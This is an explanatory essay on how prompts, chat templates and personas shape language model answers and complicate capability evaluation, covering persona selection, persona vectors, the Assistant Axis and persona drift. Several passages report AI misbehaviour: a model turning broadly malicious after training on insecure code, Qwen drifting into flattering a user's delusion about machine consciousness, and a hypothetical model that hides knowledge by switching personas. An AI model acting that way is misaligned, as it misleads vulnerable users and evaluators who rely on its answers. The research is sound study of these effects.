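# Prompts, personas and the limits of judging what a language model can do

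## What a prompt does to a language model

A language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. The prompt is all the text the program receives before it starts to write, including the question and any instructions, examples or earlier conversation before it. The prompt determines the subject and style of what the program writes, and sometimes whether it is true.

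Suppose someone gives a model the opening line "Transcript of a pub quiz, in which the Red Lion's team came last with two points out of thirty", followed by the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The model continues with "Sydney". The person then changes the opening line to "Answer key, school geography examination" and keeps the same question, and the model continues with "Canberra". Somebody who saw only the first run might conclude that the model could not name the capital of Australia. The second run shows that it could, so the wrong answer in the first run needs another explanation. Evaluators of language models face the same difficulty.

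### Prediction from a given text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. For any sequence of tokens, a model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the unfinished sentence "The Earth revolves around the ...", for which an effective model assigns a high probability to "sun" and much lower probabilities to unrelated words. If $x_1, \ldots, x_t$ are the tokens so far, the model's task is to estimate

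$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t).$$

The vertical bar means "given". Software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A whole answer is a chain of such steps, so the probability of the answer $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ after a prompt $c$ is a product:

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid c, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}).$$

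The prompt appears in every factor, which is why a few words at the start can alter everything after them.

A language model uses numbers called weights, or parameters, to turn a text into a probability distribution over the next token. A large model has billions of them. During training, developers adjust the weights repeatedly so that the token that actually came next in the training text becomes more probable. The weights stay fixed after training, so a new prompt changes only the text the model is given. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is therefore gone at the next call, unless someone includes it in the prompt again.

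The distribution for the next word depends on the whole text so far, up to the maximum length the model can process (its context window). *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A predictor that used only the last few words would miss the setting and might continue with "three course menu". The paper also describes a way to model the effect of context, by assuming that each document has a hidden context and that each context has its own distribution for the next word.

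Applied to the capital of Australia, with invented numbers, this works as follows. Let there be two kinds of document. In transcripts of bad quiz teams, the next word is "Canberra" 30% of the time; in answer keys, 98% of the time. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over the kinds of document $k$ that the prompt might belong to:

$$P(\text{Canberra} \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(\text{Canberra} \mid k, c).$$

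If the opening line makes the bad quiz team 90% probable, the probability of "Canberra" is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.98, or about 37%. If the opening line instead makes the answer key 90% probable, the probability of "Canberra" is about 91%. A real network may not calculate this sum as a separate step, and real prompts leave open far more than two possibilities. But the arithmetic shows how a prompt can make a right answer more or less probable without changing the weights.

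Reynolds and McDonell (2021) write in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that a model's distribution after a prompt covers the ways any person might continue it, including people whom whoever wrote the prompt did not have in mind. They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, an instruction to translate French to English, followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was a second French sentence, which was a reasonable continuation because nothing in the prompt ruled out a longer French passage.

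They also measured how much the prompt's format affected translation scores. On a standard French-to-English test, one version of GPT-3 scored 18.7 with OpenAI's original format and no examples. The same version scored 33.3 when the prompt held only the name of each language, a colon, and the French sentence. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The result clearly shows that the same weights can earn very different scores with different prompts, but the experiment covered only one task and models that developers have long since replaced, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to current systems.

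### From base model to chat model

Developers build a modern system in stages. In pre-training, they train a model on enormous quantities of text only to predict what comes next, producing a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Learning to predict text is enough to give the model considerable ability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page containing the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, which a model could not reliably continue without some grasp of multiplication.

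A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may not answer a question. After one exam question it may well produce another, because exam questions often appear in lists. The usual remedy is to format the prompt as a transcript with labelled turns for a user and an assistant, ending where the assistant's next turn should begin. The model is still only predicting text, but the most probable continuation is now a reply. Marks and colleagues describe an early version in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's request.

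Unlike a prompt, post-training changes the model's weights. Developers train the base model on dialogues, either by having it imitate good replies or by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more probable. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. The result is a chat model, which answers a bare question as an assistant would, without needing fourteen conversations in the prompt. Marks and colleagues call the character who answers "the Assistant". In their persona selection model, a base model learns to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them.

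A conversation in a chat window is still a transcript to the model. Software wraps each message in special markers that show where a turn begins and ends, and the pattern of markers is called the chat template. A system prompt usually comes before the conversation and contains instructions from the developer, the company that deploys the model, or an evaluator. Users rarely see it. Van Duijn and colleagues mention system prompts that assign the model a role or rule out swear words. Someone with enough access can also write the first few words of the assistant's reply and let the model continue from there. A person who types one short question into a commercial chatbot has therefore written only a small part of the prompt.

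### Examples, written reasoning and settings

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, while a zero-shot prompt contains only instructions. Examples often raise scores. Reynolds and McDonell argued that in cases like translation, the examples mostly show the model which of its existing abilities to apply, which they called "task location". They doubted that the model learns the task from the examples, because ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French. Examples can also mislead the model. When Reynolds and McDonell added one solved example to the colon prompt, the score fell from 33.3 to 27.6. They judged from the outputs that the model had treated the example as part of a continuing story.

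Chain of thought is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Writing out the steps helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text that the next step depends on, whereas a model that must answer in the first token of its reply has only one pass through its network to reach that answer. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment on GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, in which examples with written-out steps raised accuracy from 16% to 47%. Other researchers found that the single sentence "Let's think step by step" also brought large gains.

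Developers have since trained models to produce such reasoning steps without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how two systems answered a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. The system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified this line by line. The reasoning system first tried a pencil and a candle in its text, then answered with the coffee bean. Users of many current models can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much of this reasoning the model does.

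Other settings affect how software picks each token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the two basic methods. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Temperature is a number $T$ that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "Canberra" has a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 to 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy selection.

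Even then, repeated runs can differ. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that providers process requests in batches, and that this alone can change an output. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A single wrong answer is therefore only one of many answers the model could have given. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts will include at least one success 89% of the time.

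Many systems also surround the model with a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software that assembles the prompt and sends it to the model. The scaffold checks the reply for a request to run code or search the web, carries out the request, and adds the result to the next prompt. It repeats these steps until the task ends. The scaffold can also keep notes and files that would not fit into the context window, and anything it adds to the prompt is more text for the model to continue.

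### Four reasons for a failed test

With these parts in view, a failed test has at least four possible explanations.

The model may lack the ability. For example, a small model without a calculator might get the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong under every prompt and setting anyone tries.

A model may have an ability but not be disposed to use it. A chat model might refuse to answer a question about household bleach because it seems dangerous, yet answer the same question correctly when it appears on a chemistry teacher's worksheet. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures such dispositions separately from capabilities. On its scale for one disposition, models at −2 tend to withhold correct answers, while models at +2 give confident and often wrong answers to questions beyond their knowledge.

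The fault may lie in the configuration, meaning the exact model version, prompt, settings, tools and scaffold that the evaluator chose. For example, an evaluator might cap replies at fifty tokens and cut off a correct solution halfway. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of less visible faults, such as using the wrong chat template or a provider running the same model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context window. GPT-3's extra French sentence was also a configuration fault, because the prompt had not made the task clear. Reynolds and McDonell proposed that evaluators count such cases, in which the model never attempts the task, separately from failed attempts.

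Or the scoring may be wrong. A marking script that expects the letter "B" might reject the reply "Canberra", although option B was Canberra.

A single failure can have more than one of these causes, and some are hard to classify. Psychologists who study children use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand that other people can hold false beliefs and still fail the test because its wording confuses her. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) applies this idea to language models. A base model, for instance, may be unable to reply in the format that a test requires. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the same model can still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers. Such a model lacks the ability to follow the format,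 and the test hides the ability it was meant to measure.

### Capability and default performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. Performance can be good without competence or poor despite it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and one who knows it but fails from anxiety. According to the paper, researchers who study language models almost always use the distinction to discount successes rather than to excuse failures.

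For language models, it is more practical to distinguish default performance from capability. Default performance is what a model does with an ordinary prompt and no special effort. Capability is what it can do under a specified range of prompts, tools and further training. The definition has to include the range because a model with a calculator, ten attempts and a carefully revised prompt will do things that it does not do when someone simply asks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Elicitation is evaluators' term for moving a model from default performance towards capability through better prompts, examples, settings, tools, scaffolds or additional training.

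In everyday speech, people don't distinguish between a model's capability and its default performance, and they disagree about which one "the model can do this" refers to.

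## How the opening text determines which persona answers

A chat model's default performance is that of one character, the Assistant. The same weights can produce other characters, some of which know less or take questions less seriously. The text before a question affects which character answers, so it can affect the score.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues start from what a base model needs to predict text about people. In one of their examples, the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a short story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. A model can continue such a story plausibly only if it keeps track of what each character knows and wants. A persona is a character that a model has learned to simulate in this way. It may resemble a real or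 fictional person, or a robot from a film.

According to the persona selection model, pre-training gives a base model a probability distribution over personas. That distribution includes many hypotheses about the character labelled "Assistant" in a transcript, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then supplies evidence. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a reply $y$. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply gain probability, and the others lose it. For a hypothesis $h$, this has the form of Bayes' rule:

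$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(h)\, P(y \mid x, h).$$

After many examples, the distribution over personas is much narrower, but more than one persona is still possible. A system prompt or an earlier turn in the conversation is further evidence about who is speaking and shifts the probabilities again. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what a chat model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

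Marks and colleagues named the idea and collected the evidence for it, but they don't claim to have originated it. Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus each published a version in 2022. Murray Shanahan, writing with McDonell and Reynolds, described conversation with a language model as role play in 2023, and another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, returned to the subject in 2025.

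The theory is compatible with some behavior that may seem to contradict it. A model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the special syntax for calling tools, which no character in the pre-training text would have known. A model can also drop out of character. When researchers asked chat models to repeat a single word many times, the models eventually produced something like raw pre-training text. And a model may simulate a character badly, so a mistake can come from either the character or the limits of the model simulating it.

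### Evidence from training and from inside the network

Training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves on unrelated ones. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, a model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests began to express a desire to harm humans. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would have written the training replies. Someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

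A change to the insecure-code experiment supports this explanation. When researchers kept the same insecure replies but rewrote the prompts so that the user openly asked for insecure code, the model no longer became broadly malicious. On the persona account, writing insecure code is not a sign of bad character when the user has asked for it.

Most of these results came before the theory took its present form, so it explains them only after the fact. A sceptic could also object that careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so a harmless outcome would have fitted the theory equally well. The bird names result is harder to dismiss in this way, because it is hard to think of a large group of modern writers who use those names.

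Other evidence comes from measurements inside the network. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a position in a space with many dimensions, where particular directions often correspond to recognisable concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, one such direction (a "feature") is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and when the model reads a story about a character who faces one. The network seems to use the same concepts for the Assistant as for other people and characters.

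In 2025, Chen and colleagues found directions of this kind for whole character traits, including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called them persona vectors. They extracted each vector from a description of the trait. Adding the vector to a model's activations made the model show more of that trait. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all moved the activations along the same directions, which suggests that prompting and training change a model's character by similar means, as the persona selection model would predict.

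Other groups have found similar evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined 17 snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, from across its pre-training. Persona vectors appeared early and stayed stable, long before anyone had trained the model to be an assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of chat models. However, Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret features from pre-training than features that are new in post-training. If so, the available evidence favors their theory more than it should.

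### Personas as a weighted average

The weighted average from the Canberra example in the previous section works for personas too. If $c$ is the prompt and $z$ is a persona, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(\text{correct} \mid z, c).$$

The first factor is how probable each persona is after this prompt, and the second is how often that persona answers correctly. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on fitting personas to tasks, also separates these factors, calling them persona selection and persona realisation. It adds that the formula only describes the model's behaviour, and that the network need not contain a separate module for each factor.

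Suppose only two personas could answer a question on a web forum: a knowledgeable one that is right 90% of the time and a joking one that is right 10% of the time. If the opening text gives the knowledgeable persona a weight of 30% and the joker 70%, the model answers correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If the weights are instead 90% and 10%, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

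Post-training should make the opening text matter less, because it concentrates the weights on one persona. In the base model, an opening text that moves the weights from 30/70 to 90/10 multiplies the odds on the knowledgeable persona by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1, and raises the share of correct answers from 34% to 82%. If post-training has already given that persona a weight of 99%, the model starts at 89.2% correct, and a text that multiplies the odds by 21 raises this only to just under 90%. A text that multiplies the joker's odds by 21 lowers the score from 89.2% to about 76%, while the base model would fall from 82% to 34%.

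In this example, no choice of weights can bring the score above 90%, because an average can't exceed its largest value. A prompt can pass that limit only through the second factor, for instance by leading the persona to write out its working before it answers.

The weights stay concentrated only under certain conditions, one of which is the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers for turns, the model continued with code from the end of a programming notebook, as though the request were part of that file. An evaluator who uses the wrong chat template may therefore be testing something other than the Assistant.

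The other condition is that nobody explicitly asks for a different persona. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a part, so a direct request can have much more effect than a slight change in wording. In work at Anthropic published in *Circuits Updates*, Kauvar (2025) gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a system prompt that told it to be a preschool student and answer directly, then asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. With no system prompt, or with one that made it a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

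Kauvar then traced the reply with an attribution graph, a map of which features inside the network contribute to an output. The words "preschool student" activated features for preschool-age children, although the prompt didn't mention a child or an age. Those features contributed to others for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the features behind "I don't know". When he amplified just one of the child features and asked the model its age, with no role in the prompt, it answered that it was five.

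The difficulty of the problem also affected whether the preschooler refused. The preschooler was willing to give the square root of 25, and a feature meaning roughly "cannot easily be solved" stayed inactive for that problem. When Kauvar switched the feature on artificially, the preschooler became more likely to refuse. The feature was also active for the graduate student, who answered anyway, so it didn't produce the refusal on its own.

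This is one prompt on one small model, and Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary. But it clearly shows how an evaluator could reach a wrong conclusion, because the model replied that it did not know an answer that its weights contained.

### A persona and the prompt that requests it

The "preschooler prompt" is a text that somebody writes to produce the "preschooler" persona, which is a pattern in what the model writes afterwards. The two are easy to confuse, but the persona may be weaker than the prompt's writer requested or may not appear.

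Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, give a definition that keeps the two apart. They take a persona $p$, a system prompt $c$ that requests it, and a question $x$ that gives the model an opportunity to show it. A score $s_p(x, y)$ between 0 and 1 records how strongly the reply $y$ expresses the persona. The model's expression of the persona is then the average score over the replies it might give:

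$$E_p(c, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,s_p(x, y)\,].$$

For example, $p$ might be sycophancy, $c$ an instruction to agree with everything the user says, and $x$ the question "Is remote work always better than working on site?" The average can be low under an ordinary prompt and high under one that asks for the persona.

Their experiments show that an unwanted persona can remain easy to bring out after post-training. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model from Meta, 50 questions under five differently worded instructions to be impolite. Another language model rated the replies for impoliteness from 0 to 4, and the average was about 3.8. They then tried to train the impoliteness away. One method reduced the model's ability to reproduce its earlier impolite answers by about four fifths on one measure, but the average rating only fell to about 3.7. The model was still rude, largely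 in new words, as one would expect if a persona is a general way of answering rather than a stock of sentences.

Other personas were harder to obtain. For the "evil" persona, some of the models gave too few replies that both fitted the role and made sense, so the researchers had to adapt their prompts and write more.

A test of whether a persona helps with a task therefore needs to check both whether the model adopted the persona and whether the persona improved the answers. If the instruction "You are a brilliant mathematician" leaves a score unchanged, the model may have answered as the mathematician but done no better, or it may have kept answering as the Assistant.

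### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to measure where the Assistant lies among all the characters a model can play. They studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before the B is each model's size in billions of parameters.

The researchers drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle, ghost and hive. For each role, five system prompts asked the model to play it. The researchers combined these with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 replies per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model's ordinary persona, using four neutral system prompts and one run with no system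 prompt.

Another language model then sorted the replies by whether the model had fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or not played it at all. The researchers discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining replies to get a role vector, a single point representing that character. Full and partial performances of a role got separate vectors if there were at least ten replies of that kind. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

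Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main differences among the points. This method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Although the space has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 of these directions were enough to explain 70% of the variation.

The first component was very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92 between any two. Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals, but in Gemma it ran roughly from informal to systematic characters.

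The default Assistant lay almost at the end of the first component. On a scale where the role vectors span 0 to 1, it was 0.03 from the nearest edge, compared with at least 0.27 on the other components. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, by subtracting the average of all fully played roles from the average of the default replies. The roles closest to the default Assistant included generalist, interpreter and synthesiser.

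Two comparisons suggest that the axis existed before post-training. Lu and colleagues first ran the base version of Gemma over replies written by the chat version and found nearly the same components. This evidence is limited because both versions processed the same text, so the match could reflect differences already in that text, such as those between a ghost's speech and a consultant's. For the second, stronger comparison, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the matching base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The base models more often wrote as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often described a religious purpose. So the direction already represented helpful human characters, and the association with being an AI probably came later.

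Adding a vector to the activations in this way is called steering, and it tests whether a direction affects what a model writes. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically took on such a role only in part, for example as a language model that could help with legal questions. They took on the role more fully when steered away from the Assistant. As an economist, Qwen wrote that it was born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as Alex Carter, with over ten years of experience. Llama was the most likely to take on a new identity, while Gemma tended to take on nonhuman ones. With still stronger steering, the models often shifted to mystical or theatrical prose.

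### Persona drift

A conversation can move a model along the same axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the models under test. For each pairing, they ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end throughout coding and writing assistance. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved steadily away from it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift.

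The content of a user's message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model stayed near the Assistant when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit, and moved away when they pressed it to reflect on its own nature, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

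In one conversation with Qwen, the simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of machine consciousness. Qwen was cautious at first, writing that it was not aware in the way the user was. Later, after the user mentioned that their family was worried, it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

To limit drift, the researchers set a minimum for how far the activations must point towards the Assistant. With $h$ for the activations in a layer, $v$ for the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ for the minimum, they replaced $h$ at every token with

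$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The angle brackets denote how far $h$ extends along $v$. If this value is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$; otherwise nothing changes. Lu and colleagues call this activation capping. When they replayed the conversation about consciousness with the cap in place, Qwen hedged its answers instead of encouraging the user.

Capping could easily have damaged the models' abilities, so the researchers tested Qwen and Llama on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, with about 3,100 problems in all. At the best settings, capping did not lower performance, and some settings slightly improved it. The minimum that capping enforced was close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so it probably altered many answers, not just a few unusual ones. For these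 tasks, at least, the two models did not seem to need a persona far from the Assistant.

The researchers chose the settings partly based on scores from the same four benchmarks, so the result may look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test. The study shows that conversations change the character who answers, but the researchers didn't measure whether models solve fewer problems after they have drifted.

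All three models are smaller than the leading commercial systems, and none used trained reasoning, which Lu and colleagues had switched off in Qwen. The users were simulated. A single straight line is also unlikely to capture everything about a character.

### How complete the account is

Even if the Assistant is a persona, something else in the network might also influence what the model writes. Marks and colleagues treat this as an open question and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple "router", a mechanism that switches between personas according to a learned rule.

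One of their own experiments counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which a chat model is still purely a predictor of text. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the user would ask a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a request for help with poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply as the Assistant, so a pure predictor should have written "heads" about half the time. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. This bias towards the task the Assistant prefers appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model chose heads and tails about equally often.

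The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected another speaker's text. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters, but the result also fits the view that the network has preferences of its own. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the same bias in the published training stages of OLMo 3. The bias appeared in the version trained to follow instructions, at the stage where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, but at no stage of the parallel version trained to reason. The effect therefore seems to depend on the kind of post-training, not just on having an Assistant.

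The Assistant may also not be simply one persona among many. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that the Assistant has a distinct place in the internal representations of post-trained models, and that when these models recognise their own writing, they are recognising the Assistant's. This is compatible with the claim that the Assistant began as an ordinary character, but it suggests that post-training can do more than make one persona more likely than the others.

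The theory may also fit future models less well. It works best if post-training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models seemed to learn chess skills from scratch. Developers increased post-training substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful in that time, but they had not measured its usefulness.

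If a model has a router that switches between personas, its answers may not reveal everything it knows. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know. An evaluator would see the same answer in both cases, even though the model could name the winners when playing Alice.

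## The view that a failed prompt says little about the model

An evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the weights lack the knowledge or the prompt produced a character who lacks it. Some people who work with language models conclude that a failed prompt is better evidence about the prompt than about the model. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who tested GPT-3 extensively in the summer of 2020, summed up this view by writing that sampling (having the model write answers) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

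Gwern compared testing a model with a prompt to giving a child an IQ test. A child is unlikely to get a high score by accident, but a bored or frightened child can easily get a low one.

### What "can" and "cannot" claim

The asymmetry follows from what the two words mean. Let $C$ be the range of prompts under consideration, $s(c)$ the share of attempts that succeed with prompt $c$, and $\theta$ the success rate that an evaluator requires. Then

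$$\text{can}: \ \exists\, c \in C,\ s(c) \geq \theta \qquad\qquad \text{cannot}: \ \forall\, c \in C,\ s(c) < \theta.$$

A language model can do a task if and only if at least one prompt gets it to do so. One successful prompt therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failed prompt doesn't prove that it can't. A failure shows only that not every prompt works, which hardly anyone disputes. Nobody could prove that a model cannot do a task by testing every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different prompts of 100 tokens.

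Even a success shows that a model can do a task only if the success wasn't luck and $C$ excludes prompts that contain the answer. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, and if prompts could contain the answer, any model that can copy text would count as able to do any task.

A single failure still carries some information, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that a model without the ability always fails. If a model with the ability would succeed only 34% of the time with this prompt, as in the earlier example of the web forum full of jokers, it would fail 66% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

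$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.66}{0.5 \times 0.66 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.40.$$

The evaluator's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability has fallen from 50% to 40%. If the prompt would succeed 90% of the time on a model with the ability, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 9%. How much a failure should change the estimate therefore depends on how well the prompt would have worked on a capable model, and someone who has tried only one prompt rarely knows that. Whether many failures with varied prompts are together good evidence that a model lacks an ability is a separate dispute.

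### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

An early test of GPT-3 became the standard example of concluding too quickly that a model cannot do something. In July 2020 Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. In a Turing test, a judge asks questions to try to tell a machine from a human. Lacker started each session with OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which consisted of five ordinary questions with correct answers.

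GPT-3 did well when Lacker asked it trivia and many common-sense questions. It answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that Toledo is in the northwest corner of Ohio. Then Lacker asked questions that made no sense, and the model answered those just as confidently. It said that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. It also said that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600.

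Lacker wrote that GPT-3 was not quite able to say that a question was nonsense, and he recommended that anyone judging a Turing test ask nonsense questions. But he also warned that a different prompt could drastically change the model's behaviour, and noted that his own prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that everything depended on the text before the conversation. GPT-3 was completing the text with what the AI in it would plausibly answer, right or wrong. Lacker's prompt gave every question a straight answer, so a straight answer was the natural continuation even for a question about bonks. Cammarata wrote a new opening introducing a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He added two nonsense questions as examples, and the model began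 to reject such questions.

Cammarata later said that he hadn't tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti tested the idea more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). With Cammarata's prompt and the question about bonks, the token "yo" had a probability of 35.9%, and the next most likely token, "A", had 17.5%. When Sabeti forced the model to begin with "A", it wrote that a quoit has two bonks. The model could still give the confident wrong answer, but the prompt had made that answer less likely than the objection.

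Sabeti then wrote a longer prompt with thirteen example questions, five of them nonsense, and set the temperature to zero. GPT-3 treated 14 of 15 new nonsense questions as nonsense. The exception was a request for the volume of a square, which people also get wrong. GPT-3 treated 29 of 36 sensible questions as sensible. Most of the seven it got wrong were questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

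These scores somewhat overstate GPT-3's performance. GPT-3 first rejected the question "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. It answered after Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions to the prompt, and he counted this as a success. He also rewrote some of the nonsense examples as eight sensible questions, which he left out of the totals. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" Including all eight would lower the score on sensible questions from 29 of 36 to 31 of 44.

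The episode refutes the claim that GPT-3 could not object to a nonsense question. It is much weaker evidence that the model could tell nonsense from sense, since GPT-3 might have been reacting to unusual words or to similarity with the examples. Davis (2022) later tested this possibility.

### Why a text predictor may answer below its ability

Cammarata's explanation applies to any model that continues documents. If a prompt resembles a document full of mistakes, like the transcript of the losing pub quiz team, a model with more knowledge may give a worse answer than one with less, because it predicts the mistakes more accurately.

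Sabeti showed a similar effect in another post, *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020). He gave GPT-3 the title and author of an invented story, "They Come From The Earth", and changed only the line above them. One version described the story as an award-winning short story, and another as a story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers. He kept the first five stories from each of four versions. Under the award-winning heading, a crowd watched a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". Under the fan fiction heading, children found wriggling black things in the ground that turned out to be cockroaches, and the writing had more spelling mistakes. Sabeti concluded that when GPT-3 fails at a task, "that only proves that your prompt didn't work". He judged the stories himself, knowing which heading each one had, so this is an illustration rather than a controlled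 test.

Marks and colleagues defend their persona selection model with an example that is useful for thinking about such mistakes. Suppose a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it or otherwise been unable to write a better-informed character. The line may also serve another purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers through the digits in the book. Marks and colleagues think only the coded message would count against their model, because an author who makes the mistake deliberately or out of ignorance is still writing a character.

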